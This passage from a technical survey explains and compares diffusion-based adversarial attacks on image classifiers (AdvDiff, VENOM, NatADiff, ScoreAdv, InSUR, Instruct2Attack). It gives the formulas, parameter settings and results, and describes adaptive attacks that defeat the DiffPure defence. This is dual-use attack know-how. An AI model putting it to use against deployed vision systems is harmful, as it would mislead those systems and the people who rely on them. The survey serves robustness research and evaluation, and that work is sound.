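This is the same bell curve with its mean shifted by $s\,\sigma_t^2 g$. The attack takes the gradient at the sampled image instead of at the mean, since the two are close.

The deterministic DDIM sampler adds no fresh noise, so $\sigma_t$ is zero and the rule above would change nothing. For DDIM, which *AdvDiff* used on ImageNet, the attack alters the noise estimate instead:

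$$
\hat\epsilon=\tilde\epsilon-s\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log f(\tilde y\mid x_t).
$$

The sampler subtracts the estimated noise from the picture, so subtracting the gradient from the estimate adds it to the picture. The factor $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$ scales the gradient and shrinks as the noise disappears, so the adjustments get smaller too.

After finishing a picture $x_0$, the attack also changes the starting noise and generates again:

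$$
x_T\leftarrow x_T+a\,\bar\sigma_T^2\,\nabla_{x_0}\log f(\tilde y\mid x_0),
$$

where $a$ is another strength setting and $\bar\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the noise at the last step. The gradient describes how to change the finished picture, and the attack adds it directly to the noise, so nothing has to pass back through the denoising network. The derivation is a linear approximation that treats the starting noise as close to the finished image. The two are far apart, so the theory gives this step little support. It also matters less in practice. *AdvDiff* reports that the nudges alone already succeed most of the time, and that repeating the noise change too often lowers image quality. The ImageNet experiments used five rounds.

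### Why small, late nudges do less damage

A GAN search alters an image only by changing the short list of random numbers that the GAN takes as input. During training, the GAN received only purely random lists, so a list with a gradient added is unlike any of its training inputs, and a small change to the list can change the whole image. The result is often distorted or shows the wrong class. Optimising a diffusion latent directly until the classifier fails carries a similar risk, because it can make the latent unlike anything the denoising network normally receives.

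Adversarial guidance spreads the change over many denoising steps. After each adjustment, the network continues denoising towards the true class and removes part of whatever does not fit. This repairs damage but also weakens the attack. *AdvDiff* gives this weakening as the reason earlier diffusion attacks, which inserted steps of an ordinary pixel attack, needed those steps to be large. An adjustment near the end can be small because fewer denoising steps remain to erase it.

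Timing also matters because an ordinary classifier gives little useful guidance on the noisy early pictures. The ImageNet settings apparently limit the nudges to the last fifth of the steps, when the subject and layout are in place and mostly details can still change.

AdvDiff's measured benefit over the older GAN search depends on the metric. AdvDiff raised its generator's FID from 12.3 to 16.2, an increase of 31%, and the GAN search, rerun on BigGAN, raised FID by the same percentage. Precision, the share of generated images whose features fall within the range of real ones, dropped less under AdvDiff (from 0.94 to 0.90) than under the GAN search (from 0.95 to 0.81). Twenty people also checked 50 adversarial MNIST digits from each method, and they flagged 42.5% of the GAN's images and 10.2% of AdvDiff's as showing the wrong digit.

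The MNIST experiments also tested adversarial training. A classifier trained on pixel attacks labelled 79.2% of PGD images correctly, but only 13.5% of AdvDiff images. Training on AdvDiff images instead, with a thousand per digit, raised accuracy on AdvDiff images to 32.0%. *AdvDiff* attributes the limited gain to the endless supply of starting noise, which lets an attacker keep producing images unlike those in the training set.

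### Switching the guidance off: VENOM

AdvDiff keeps applying adversarial guidance after the image already fools the classifier, and the extra guidance can only harm the image. *VENOM* (Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao, 2025) adds a rule to prevent this. At each step, the attack decodes the current latent and classifies the result. Guidance starts on, turns off once the classifier gives the wrong label, and turns back on if later denoising restores the right label. After two failed attempts at an image, guidance stays on.

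The attack also smooths the direction of the push with momentum:

$$
v_t=\beta\,v_{t+1}+(1-\beta)\,\nabla_{z_{t-1}}\log f(\tilde y\mid D(z_{t-1})),\qquad z^{*}_{t-1}=z_{t-1}+s\,v_t .
$$

The step number counts down, so $v_{t+1}$ is the direction from the previous step. With $\beta=0.5$, the value that gave the lowest FID, each push is half old direction and half new gradient. If the tester doesn't choose a wrong label to target, the attack targets the class the classifier ranks highest after the true one.

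Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues tested the two additions separately on Stable Diffusion, with a ResNet-50 as the target.

| Version | Success rate | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 98.80% | 36.11 |
| Momentum only | 99.83% | 32.50 |
| Switch only | 98.89% | 15.09 |
| Both | 99.18% | 14.49 |

The switch accounts for nearly all of the improvement in FID. Momentum improves FID slightly and raises the success rate by only 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points. Plain AdvDiff, rerun on the same generator, succeeded 98.80% of the time with an FID of 34.25, and it strongly distorted some pictures.

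VENOM can start from a prompt alone or from a photograph, which it first inverts. When it started from photographs, it fooled the ResNet-50 98.7% of the time.

### Steering towards the boundary between classes: NatADiff

*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) objects that plain adversarial guidance may be an old-fashioned pixel attack in another form when it hardly changes the picture. Classifier guidance originally used a classifier trained on noisy images, which made it harder to fool with small patterns. But an off-the-shelf classifier misclassifies images very close to almost every natural image. The diffusion model pulls the picture towards natural images while the classifier's gradient pulls it towards the nearest misclassified image, so the result is a natural image with a faint pattern on it.

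AdvDiff's own measurements fit this account. Its images had an average LPIPS of only 0.03, and the DiffPure defence, which removes faint patterns, cut the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 41.6%. A second version, which pushes away from the true label instead of towards a wrong one, still had a 75.2% success rate after DiffPure, but its FID was worse, at 22.8. When Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues tried that version on photographs, they judged the results too degraded to count as valid.

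Classifiers' mistakes on real photographs often have a visible cause. Collins and colleagues examined which parts of several misclassified photographs pushed a ResNet-50 towards its wrong answer. For a school bus misclassified as a snowplough, the gradient was concentrated on the bus and the snowbanks beside the road. NatADiff tries to create such misleading cues by using the diffusion model itself to generate features of the wrong class.

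Suppose the true class is "tiger" and the wrong one "toilet paper". At each step the attack runs the denoising network with an empty prompt, with "tiger", and with "toilet paper and tiger". Writing $\epsilon_\varnothing$, $\epsilon_y$ and $\epsilon_{y\cap\tilde y}$ for the three noise estimates, it combines them as

$$
\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+(1-\mu)\,\omega\,(\epsilon_y-\epsilon_\varnothing)+\mu\,\rho\,(\epsilon_{y\cap\tilde y}-\epsilon_\varnothing)-s\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\hat g_t .
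$$

The weights $\omega$ and $\rho$ set how strongly the image follows each prompt, and raising $\mu$ moves the image from the true class towards the mixture. At $\mu=0$, only the tiger prompt and the classifier's guidance $\hat g_t$ steer the image.

NatADiff also calculates the push differently. The classifier receives the predicted clean image, not the noisy one. The attack makes several transformed copies of that image, averages the classifier's outputs on them, and scales the gradient to length one. A faint pixel pattern rarely survives such transformations, so the averaged gradient favours larger, visible features. To protect image quality, the sampler sometimes adds noise back and repeats a stretch of denoising, which can correct a bad step. All this makes the attack slow, at about 103 seconds per picture.

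Collins and colleagues generated 2,000 images per run with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They attacked two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, and a large transformer, ViT-H. When they targeted a randomly chosen wrong class, the success rates were 96.9%, 97.9% and 98.5%, respectively. They also targeted the wrong class whose name was most similar to the true one, according to CLIP's text encoder. This raised all three rates above 99%, partly by allowing mild errors such as confusing two similar dog breeds.

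NatADiff's gain over plain adversarial guidance appears on classifiers that the attack did not use. Averaged over nine classifiers, including the ResNet-50 that supplied the gradient, plain guidance towards random wrong classes succeeded 39.0% of the time. NatADiff reached 52.1% at $\mu=0$ and 56.8% at its chosen setting of $\mu=0.2$. The mixed prompt, which gives "adversarial boundary guidance" its name, therefore contributed less than the other changes. Leaving out the transformed copies at $\mu=0.2$ lowered the success rate by about eight points.

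Raising $\mu$ further, to 0.5, increased the average success rate to 69.5% and improved FID against real ImageNet photographs from 66.5 to 61.7, but the pictures began to contain both objects, or only the wrong one. The label "toilet paper" is correct for a picture of toilet paper, and for a picture of a tiger next to a roll it at most identifies the other object. Neither the success rate nor FID reflected this problem, and Collins and colleagues chose 0.2 after looking at the pictures. They also found artefacts in the pictures aimed at random wrong classes for ViT-H, and say that these inflated the success rate.

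### Keeping a photograph's content: ScoreAdv

Pictures generated from noise can't be used to test how a classifier responds to variations on a particular photograph. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) keeps AdvDiff's nudge and its change to the starting noise, and adds an optional reference photograph.

A saliency map decides which parts of the photograph to retain. It gives each region a weight according to how much it supports the classifier's answer. To build it, a method called ScoreCAM takes the patterns of activity in one of the classifier's layers, enlarges each to the size of the photograph and uses it as a mask. Masks that leave the classifier confident in the true class get a high weight, and the weighted sum is the map $m$. At every denoising step, the attack adds the appropriate amount of noise to the photograph and blends it with the nudged image $\tilde x_{t-1}$:

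$$
x_{t-1}=(1-m)\odot\tilde x_{t-1}+m\odot x^{\text{ref}}_{t-1},
$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Where $m$ is near 1 the photograph dominates, and where it is near 0 the generator is free to invent.

The map shows what the classifier relies on, which may not be what a person would look at. If a classifier recognised sharks mainly by the water around them, the map would preserve the water and let the shark change. Huang and Tang tested two other kinds of saliency map, and both gave lower success rates and worse FID, which supports the choice of ScoreCAM. But they report no run without a map, so their experiments don't show how much the map itself contributes.

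ScoreAdv used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, one per class, and Guided Diffusion, a pixel-based model that OpenAI trained on ImageNet. Its ten target models included convolutional networks, transformers and MLPs. It attacked four of them directly, with white-box success rates of 97.6% for ResNet-50, 100% for VGG19, 93.4% for Inception-v3 and 88.7% for ViT-B, a smaller transformer than ViT-H. Its FID was 44.9, slightly better than the 45.4 for AdvDiffuser, a diffusion attack that inserts pixel-attack steps. The image-quality comparison leaves out AdvDiff, which had come closest to ScoreAdv's success rates on most targets.

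### Predicting the finished picture early

The prompt "a dog sitting on the floor" doesn't specify the breed, pose, room or lighting, so many pictures would satisfy it, and several are still possible halfway through denoising. An adversarial change calculated from the half-formed picture may suit one of these, while the remaining steps produce another. Hu and colleagues found that the best adversarial direction could change from step to step, so patterns added early had little effect on the final image.

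Their framework, InSUR (instruction uncertainty reduction), looks ahead before each nudge. From the current latent $x_t$ it takes a few long DDIM jumps, at most four, to a rough version of the finished picture. It then adjusts $x_t$ to increase the classifier's error on that rough version, and takes one ordinary small step from the adjusted latent:

$$
x'_t=\arg\max_{x}\;L\big(f(\underbrace{F_k\circ\cdots\circ F_1}_{\text{long jumps to the end}}(x))\big),\qquad x_{t-1}=F(x'_t).
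$$

Here $L$ is the classifier's error, $F$ is the small DDIM step, and $F_1,\dots,F_k$ are the long jumps. The small step keeps the adjustment but discards the rough picture, and the next step makes a new prediction. This method is a compromise between SD-NAE, which computes the gradient through every step, and AdvDiff, which uses none of the future steps. With one jump, the rough picture is the same clean-image estimate that NatADiff gives to its classifier.

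To preserve the image's subject, the sampler runs an unattacked copy of the denoising process in parallel and limits the distance between the two latents. Like VENOM's switch, it also stops adjusting once the predicted image fools the classifier with high enough probability.

In a test on broad categories with ViT-B supplying the gradient, looking ahead with one jump raised the average success rate over six classifiers from 43.3% to 54.7%, and four jumps raised it to 60.1%. The time per picture grew from 4.5 to 7.9 seconds. Hu and colleagues note that in the example they examined, success against the attacked classifier was close to 100% with or without looking ahead, so looking ahead helps by producing patterns that also work on other classifiers.

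A prompt can also omit detail the attack needs. Given only a class name such as "canoe", the generator tends to paint a uniform background, which leaves little room for an attack. InSUR weakens the prompt's influence near the edges of the picture so that the background can vary. This raised the success rate from 48.3% to 52.3% under a tight limit on the distance from the unattacked copy, but made no difference under a looser limit.

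The same sampler works on 3D objects, with the pretrained generator Trellis in place of Stable Diffusion. Trellis first produces a coarse shape and then a latent for the details, which a decoder turns into thousands of small coloured blobs called Gaussian splats. A renderer turns the splats into an image from any camera position. Because the renderer is differentiable, the classifier's gradient can travel back to the latent. InSUR keeps the coarse shape and alters only the details. It averages the gradient over random camera positions so that the object fools the classifier from many angles.

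Against a ResNet-50 classifying videos of the rotating objects, the attack succeeded 92.2% of the time, compared with 45.1% without the early prediction. These rates count only the 21.5% of objects that the classifier recognised before the attack, so most of its errors came from the generator or the unusual look of the generated objects. Hu and colleagues also moved adversarial objects into the 3D program Blender and changed the lighting, materials and camera. These changes raised the classifier's accuracy from 7.7% to 20.0%, so much of the attack's effect remained.

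### Comparing the scores

The main ImageNet results look easy to rank, but each score describes a different test.

| Attack and source | Generator | Starting material | Pictures | Success with ResNet-50 as target | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff, *AdvDiff* | Latent diffusion model trained on ImageNet classes | Class label | Not stated; average of five runs | 99.8% | FID 16.2 |
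| VENOM, Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion | Prompt | 2,330 | 99.2% | FID 14.5 |
| NatADiff, Collins and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Prompts with both class names | 2,000 per run | 96.9% (random wrong class) | FID 66.5 |
| ScoreAdv, Huang and Tang | Guided Diffusion, trained on ImageNet | Class label and optional photograph | 1,000 | 97.6% | FID 44.9 |
| InSUR, Hu and colleagues | Stable Diffusion | Prompt | 6,000 | 62.0% (average over six classifiers) | LPIPS 0.031 |

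The rates near 100% show that a tester with the classifier's gradients can almost always find a generated picture that the classifier gets wrong. Like SD-NAE's rate, they don't estimate how often the classifier fails in use. They are also too close to 100% to rank the attacks. The attacks differ more in how many of their pictures still show the true class, but no person had to confirm that a picture did before it counted toward these rates. InSUR's 62.0% is lower because five of the six classifiers in the average weren't used in the attack. InSUR also counts a success only when the classifier labelled the unattacked copy correctly.

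VENOM's results on other classifiers are hard to interpret because classifiers also mislabel unattacked pictures. Before testing VENOM, Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues generated pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet class names, and their ResNet-50 labelled only 40% correctly. They dropped the names that led to errors and kept 466, but accuracy was still only 72%. VENOM's pictures fooled a ViT 35.0% of the time. If the ViT also mislabels about a quarter of unattacked pictures, most of the apparent transfer is ordinary error.

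NatADiff's results probably include such errors too. In a small test with very weak guidance, where ViT-H supplied the gradient, ViT-H mislabelled 30% of 50 pictures and eight other classifiers mislabelled between 24% and 34%, so the attack was evidently having little effect. The average of 56.8% at full strength should therefore be compared with an error rate of perhaps 30%, rather than the 5.7% that Collins and colleagues report for unattacked photographs.

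Invalid pictures inflate transfer rates further. In the reruns by Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues, SD-NAE beat VENOM on all the other undefended classifiers, but nearly half of its pictures were invalid. They conclude that only the white-box rate is reliable without human inspection, though invalid pictures can inflate that rate too.

FID values are just as hard to compare. VENOM's 14.5 measures the distance to unattacked pictures from the same generator, while NatADiff's 66.5 is the distance to real photographs. FID also depends heavily on the number of pictures. With the same prompt wording, NatADiff's FID was 66.5 for 2,000 pictures and 201.1 for 150. Hu and colleagues avoid FID as a main score because an attack might fool the network that computes it, and because they are not trying to match the overall distribution of images.

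Different groups report very different success rates for the same attack. AdvDiff's white-box success rate against ResNet-50 is 99.8% in the original paper and 92.1% in Huang and Tang's rerun. Hu and colleagues also reran it and found an average of 4.9% over six classifiers. ResNet-50, which supplied the gradient, was one of the six, so the rate against it was at most about 29%. *AdvDiff* warns that the two strength settings need adjusting for each diffusion model, which may explain the low rate. Huang and Tang also report a transfer rate of 18.7% for NatADiff on Inception-v3, while Collins and colleagues report 60.1%. Some of Huang and Tang's numbers for VENOM exactly match the original paper's results on photographs, so they probably copied them instead of running the attack on their own 1,000 images.

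For a new dataset, the choice of generator matters more than these rankings. VENOM, NatADiff and the 2D version of InSUR need only prompts, Stable Diffusion and a classifier for the dataset. The main results for AdvDiff and ScoreAdv rely on dataset-specific generators, because both attacked ImageNet classifiers using diffusion models trained on ImageNet. AdvDiff's rule also runs on Stable Diffusion, but with the distortions that VENOM was designed to fix. A prompt is also not always enough. More than half of ImageNet's class names failed VENOM's screening because the name was ambiguous, the generator drew the wrong thing, or the classifier misclassified the image.

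## White-box tests that edit photographs on instruction: Instruct2Attack

Starting from a labelled photograph avoids most of the trouble with prompts, because somebody has already decided what it shows. *Instruct2Attack* (I2A; Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) edits a labelled photograph according to a written instruction, such as "make it in snow", while searching for a version of the edit that the target classifier gets wrong. I2A uses InstructPix2Pix, a latent diffusion model that other researchers had trained to edit pictures on instruction, and leaves its weights unchanged.

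### Weakening the guidance

InstructPix2Pix starts from random noise, as Stable Diffusion does, but both the photograph and the text guide the denoising. The instruction's text embedding $c_L$ enters the denoising network through its cross-attention layers. The encoder turns the photograph into a latent $c_I$, which the network receives at every step along with the noisy latent. The tester therefore doesn't have to invert the photograph, which avoids the errors that inversion introduces.

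At each step the network runs three times: with neither input, with the photograph alone, and with both. The differences between these noise estimates measure what the photograph and the instruction each contribute. I2A scales the two differences with arrays $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\tilde\epsilon=\;&\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,\varnothing)\\
&+s_I\,\alpha\odot\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_I,\varnothing)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,\varnothing)\big]\qquad\text{(follow the photograph)}\\
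&+s_T\,\beta\odot\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_I,c_L)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_I,\varnothing)\big]\qquad\text{(follow the instruction)}
\end{aligned}
$$

The guidance weights are $s_I=1.5$ and $s_T=7.5$, the editor's usual values. The arrays $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have the same shape as the latent, with entries between 0 and 1. When every entry is 1, the formula gives the ordinary edit. Lowering an entry of $\alpha$ reduces the photograph's influence on one part of the picture, and lowering an entry of $\beta$ does the same for the instruction. The same arrays apply at all 20 denoising steps.

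The pictures measure 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so a pixel attack can adjust 196,608 numbers. I2A adjusts two arrays, each the size of the latent, which is a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers at each position. Together they hold 8,192 numbers, one for every 24 pixel values. I2A also has less freedom with each number, because it can only turn down two influences that the editor already applies, while a pixel attack can add any pattern that fits within its limit.

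### The search

The search maximises the classifier's error, with a penalty for pictures that end up too far from the photograph:

$$
\max_{\alpha,\beta}\;J=\underbrace{L\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}),y\big)}_{\text{fool the target}}-\;\lambda\,\underbrace{\max\big(0,\;d(x_{\text{adv}},x)-\gamma\big)}_{\text{stay near the photograph}}
$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $x_{\text{adv}}$ the edited picture, $y$ the correct label, $L$ the cross-entropy error and $d$ the LPIPS distance, computed with a small image classifier called AlexNet. The penalty is zero as long as the distance stays within the limit $\gamma=0.3$, and above that it grows in proportion to the excess, with $\lambda=100$. Each round updates both arrays in the same way:

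$$
\alpha\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(\alpha+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\alpha J)\big),\qquad
\beta\leftarrow\operatorname{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(\beta+\eta\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\beta J)\big).
$$

This method applies projected gradient descent, the standard pixel attack, to the guidance instead of the pixels. Every entry starts at 1 and moves by $\eta=0.1$ each round, so ten rounds are enough to bring it to 0 and switch off an influence at one position. As in SD-NAE, the gradient passes back through the decoder and all the denoising steps. The sampler adds fresh noise as it denoises, but Liu and colleagues fix the random seed, so the same arrays always produce the same picture.

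The search stops when the classifier is wrong and the picture is within the LPIPS limit, or after 200 rounds. A full search runs the denoising network 12,000 times for one photograph (200 rounds, 20 steps per round, three runs per step), not counting the gradients. If the final picture is still over the limit, the attack sets $s_T$ to zero and raises $s_I$ until the picture is close enough, then restores as much of the instruction as the limit allows. This correction could remove most of the edit, but it seldom needs to change much. In a test of different values of $\lambda$, no picture exceeded the limit at $\lambda=100$, compared with 28.8% at $\lambda=10$.

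### Writing an instruction for every photograph

Four of the instructions apply to any picture: "make it in snow", "make it at night", "make it a sketch painting" and "make it a vintage photo". Others only make sense for some subjects, and writing one by hand for each of several thousand photographs would take too long. Liu and colleagues generate these with two general-purpose models. BLIP-2 captions the photograph, and GPT-4, used with text only, turns the caption and class name into an editing instruction. For a photograph of a panda, the instruction was to add bamboo in the background, and for two dogs in a tub, it was to fill the tub with water.

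The prompt to GPT-4 contains 50 handwritten examples and several rules. The edit must not change the object's category, for instance by turning a beer glass into a wine glass. It should keep the object's typical features, so a green mamba stays green. The scene should remain plausible, and an indoor scene should stay indoors. Because the caption may contain mistakes, GPT-4 should rely on the class name. In one example, the caption describes a chinchilla being fed with a toothbrush, the class is "syringe", and the suggested edit is to make the chinchilla white.

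The rules protect the labelled object but don't stop the edit from adding another. For a photograph of a baby's crib, GPT-4 suggested "Add a teddy bear." ImageNet has a teddy bear class, so a classifier that answered "teddy" would be naming something in the picture, as with NatADiff's tiger and toilet paper. The handwritten examples aren't always plausible, and one moves a bug on a car to Mars.

The automatic instructions worked about as well as the general ones. Average accuracy across all the classifiers in the main experiment was 17.59% with GPT-4's instructions and between 15.41% and 17.64% with the four general ones. A tester with a new dataset therefore needs labelled photographs and class names but no hand-written prompts. Liu and colleagues also ran the attack on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, without retraining the editor.

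### Results on ImageNet

The main experiment used the 5,000 ImageNet photographs on which RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their resistance to pixel attacks. Liu and colleagues attacked 22 classifiers built from six networks, ranging from the small ResNet-18 to Swin-L, a large transformer. Six of the classifiers were undefended, ten were adversarially trained and six were protected by DiffPure. The results give accuracy after the attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack. For I2A, accuracy is averaged over the five instructions. Trying all five on each photograph and counting the attack as successful if any of them worked would give lower numbers.

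Without an attack, the 22 classifiers averaged 73.97% accuracy. I2A lowered this to 16.90%. The next best attack in the main comparison, StAdv, which slightly bends the image by moving its pixels, lowered it to 37.81%. An adversarially trained Swin-L that led the leaderboard at the time labelled 78.92% of untouched photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 59.56% under AutoAttack, a standard set of pixel attacks, with a limit of 4/255, and to 4.98% under I2A.

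Older attacks do better on undefended classifiers. PGD lowered accuracy to 0.00% on all six, while I2A left it between 1.20% and 9.32%. StAdv also beat I2A on each of the six. StAdv's pictures transferred slightly better between undefended classifiers, where accuracy averaged 54.71%, against 57.15% for I2A. But I2A's pictures transferred much better between adversarially trained classifiers, with accuracy of 39.90%, against 60.75% for StAdv.

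I2A pictures made against Swin-L left ResNet-18 with 17.42% accuracy, which Liu and colleagues describe as a black-box success rate of 82.58%. That rate includes photographs that ResNet-18 would have mislabeled anyway. The undefended ResNet-18 mislabels 30% of unedited photographs and the adversarially trained one 47%, so the attack accounts for much less than 82.58%.

Adversarially trained classifiers did slightly worse under I2A than undefended ones. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, had 9.32% accuracy under attack when undefended and 4.95% after adversarial training. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because I2A's pictures are like natural images, on which adversarial training lowers accuracy. This explains only part of the gap, since the undefended network kept 11% of its original accuracy under attack and the trained one kept 6%.

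### A limit of 0.3 and a limit of 4/255

The 59.56% and 4.98% figures were measured under very different limits. A limit of 4/255 allows each colour value to change by at most 1.6% of its range. An LPIPS limit of 0.3 allows a summer scene to become a winter one, which changes many pixels by far more than that. Swin-L had been adversarially trained only against the first kind of change. *AdvAD* (2025), which proposes an attack with very small changes, excludes unrestricted attacks from its tests of robustness and transfer because, it argues, such results are comparable only when the attacks are allowed changes of similar size.

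A fairer test appears in the supplement to *Instruct2Attack*. The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) adds optimised noise directly to the photograph, like PGD, but under an LPIPS limit instead of a pixel limit. Liu and colleagues gave it the same limit of 0.3. Grouping their results by defence gives these average accuracies:

| Classifiers | No attack | PGD (4/255) | StAdv | LPA (LPIPS 0.3) | I2A (LPIPS 0.3) |
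|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 undefended | 80.0% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| 10 adversarially trained | 69.7% | 47.5% | 43.1% | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| 6 behind DiffPure | 75.0% | 73.8% | 65.5% | 73.0% | 50.2% |
| All 22 | 74.0% | 41.8% | 37.8% | 20.2% | 16.9% |

With equal limits, LPA's noise was a stronger attack than I2A on all 16 classifiers without DiffPure. For example, the adversarially trained Swin-L scored 1.40% under LPA and 4.98% under I2A. The adversarially trained classifiers therefore collapsed mostly because of the larger limit, and a tester could have produced the same collapse without an image editor. I2A leads LPA in the overall average only because of the six classifiers protected by DiffPure.

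I2A still has advantages over LPA because its pictures contain recognisable changes instead of optimised noise and transfer 14.91 percentage points better between adversarially trained classifiers. But two pictures with equal LPIPS may not look equally natural. Both searches also use the gradient of LPIPS to stay within the limit, so they may find pictures whose score is too low for how different they look to a person.

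### DiffPure, with and without adaptation

In the main experiment, I2A and the older attacks targeted the undefended classifier, and DiffPure then processed the finished pictures. Swin-L labelled 55.18% of the I2A pictures correctly, compared with 73.56% for the strongest older attack on that classifier, which overlays artificial fog.

An adaptive attack includes the defence in its search. This is difficult with DiffPure, which is slow to differentiate and gives a different result each time. Liu and colleagues combined two standard techniques, replacing the purification step with a simpler function when computing the gradient and averaging the gradient over several random runs. Because this takes a lot of computation, they limited the test to 200 photographs, the snow instruction and at most 50 rounds. The table gives accuracy first without adaptation and then with it.

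| Classifier behind DiffPure | No attack | PGD | StAdv | LPA | I2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 70.0% | 68.5% → 44.0% | 57.0% → 34.0% | 67.5% → 34.0% | 43.5% → 7.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.0% | 75.0% → 56.0% | 59.0% → 40.5% | 74.5% → 46.0% | 52.5% → 9.0% |
| Swin-B | 80.0% | 75.5% → 68.5% | 69.0% → 52.5% | 75.0% → 62.5% | 52.0% → 20.5% |

The sample is small (7.0% is 14 photographs), but the differences are too large to be chance. It is less certain that noise attacks are this weak against DiffPure. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu Yuezhang and Xue-Xin Wei, 2025, not the Liu and Wei of *Instruct2Attack*) found that part of the defence's apparent strength comes from its randomness. A gradient computed for one random run is a poor guide to the next, and averaging over runs does not fully solve the problem. The paper cites evaluations on CIFAR-10, a dataset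 of small pictures in ten classes. The original DiffPure paper reported 70.64% accuracy under attack, a later evaluation with full gradients found about 47%, and one that also controlled the randomness found 16.8%. With better gradients, PGD and LPA may therefore reduce accuracy more than the table shows. I2A might too, because the same problem affects its gradients.

Liu and Wei also attribute DiffPure's protection to compression, rather than to the usual explanation that it removes the noise and brings the picture back towards the original. In their CIFAR-10 tests, the purified picture ended up further from the original than the attacked one had been, with the average distance rising from about 1.1 to 3.6. With the randomness held fixed, DiffPure maps a cluster of nearby pictures to a cluster about a quarter as wide, which shrinks the differences an attacker has introduced. This compression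 acts mainly on changes that make a picture unlike natural images and leaves changes from one natural-looking picture to another largely intact, which gives I2A an advantage over noise against DiffPure.

The advantage may depend on the kind of purifier. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) observes that unrestricted attacks often generate their pictures with the same diffusion model that the defence uses to purify them. It proposes a defence that uses a different type of diffusion model, which sharpens low-resolution pictures, and tests it against *AdvDiff* and DiffAttack. I2A's editor and DiffPure's purifier are separate models, so this observation applies less directly to I2A.

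### What the plain edit does

Snow alone might confuse a classifier. To find out how much of the damage comes from the instruction, Liu and colleagues ran the snow edit on 500 photographs with both arrays fixed at 1, and then with the search allowed to change one array or both. All the classifiers in this test were undefended. Three of the six are shown here:

| Version | ResNet-18 | ConvNeXt-B | Swin-L |
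|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 69.6% | 84.2% | 82.4% |
| Plain snow edit | 64.0% | 81.0% | 82.4% |
| Search over $\beta$ (instruction) only | 24.8% | 50.0% | 54.2% |
| Search over $\alpha$ (photograph) only | 19.0% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| Search over both | 2.0% | 11.2% | 8.8% |

The plain edit lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 5.6 percentage points and did not lower Swin-L's. Almost all of the drop in accuracy comes from the search. The array that weakens the photograph's influence is also more effective on its own than the one that weakens the instruction's, so an important part of the attack is letting the editor change the photograph in ways the instruction doesn't describe.

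This is a valuable control, and the studies of SD-NAE lack an equivalent. But Liu and colleagues report no plain-edit accuracy for adversarially trained classifiers, so we can't tell how much of Swin-L's drop in accuracy from 78.92% to 4.98% a harmless snow edit would have caused. They also didn't test random arrays, which would distort the picture too by weakening the guidance at random places. Some of those distortions would fool a classifier without any gradient.

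Loosening the LPIPS limit makes the attack stronger but the pictures worse. ResNet-18's accuracy was 15.6% at a limit of 0.1, 2.0% at 0.3 and 0.2% at 0.5, while FID rose from 34.7 to 56.7 and then 73.4. Liu and colleagues chose 0.3 as a compromise. This allows about as much change as editing without an attack, which they report gives an average LPIPS of 0.29 from the original photograph.

### Whether the label survives

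A drop in accuracy shows that the classifier failed only if the edited picture still shows the labelled object. Liu and colleagues don't report having people check this. The LPIPS limit can't replace a human check, because LPIPS measures change over the whole picture. ImageNet separates more than a hundred breeds of dog, and if a dog takes up little of the picture, redrawing its ears and muzzle could change its breed while barely affecting the LPIPS distance. Edits that turn a photograph into a sketch or a night scene can also hide the details that distinguish similar classes.

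The plain edits seem to preserve the subject, since Swin-L recognised as many snowy pictures as originals. The attacked pictures have changed in other ways, but the transfer results offer a rough check on them. Undefended classifiers still gave the original label to 57.15% of the pictures made against other undefended classifiers, which they would rarely do if the object had gone. At least half of the pictures therefore probably kept their subject. The rest must include some transferred errors, some mistakes the classifiers would have made on the original photographs, and some pictures whose correct label changed, in unknown proportions.

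A better editor than InstructPix2Pix might preserve more labels. *Instruction-based Image Editing* (Zang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the field from GANs to diffusion models and then autoregressive models, which build a picture piece by piece, and also covers commercial editing services. Not all of these could replace InstructPix2Pix, because I2A needs the editor's gradients, which a service that returns only finished pictures doesn't provide, and separate guidance from the photograph and the text at each denoising step.

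### Are these errors about rare scenes?

Liu and colleagues regard the failures as ordinary generalisation errors. They treat I2A's pictures as natural images and think a classifier that gets one wrong has not learned enough about scenes of that kind. They suggest that training sets contain too few combinations such as a familiar object at night or in snow. If so, I2A would be a good tool for finding out which photographs to collect.

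Their own results mostly count against this. The snow edit lowered accuracy only slightly before the search began. All five instructions led to similar accuracy, although a vintage photograph and a night scene differ from the training data in different ways. An LPIPS limit of 0.1, about a third of what an ordinary edit uses, leaves much less room for snow, yet ResNet-18 still misclassified 84% of the pictures.

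The undefended classifiers averaged 6.5% accuracy on I2A's pictures. When the attack wasn't adapted to DiffPure, placing DiffPure in front of the classifiers raised this to 50.2%, which restores about 59% of the lost accuracy. Purification wouldn't normally turn a snowy scene back into a summer one, so most of the errors must have depended on finer details that the added noise and the purifier changed. The adaptive attack shows that I2A can also find errors that survive purification, but only by searching for them.

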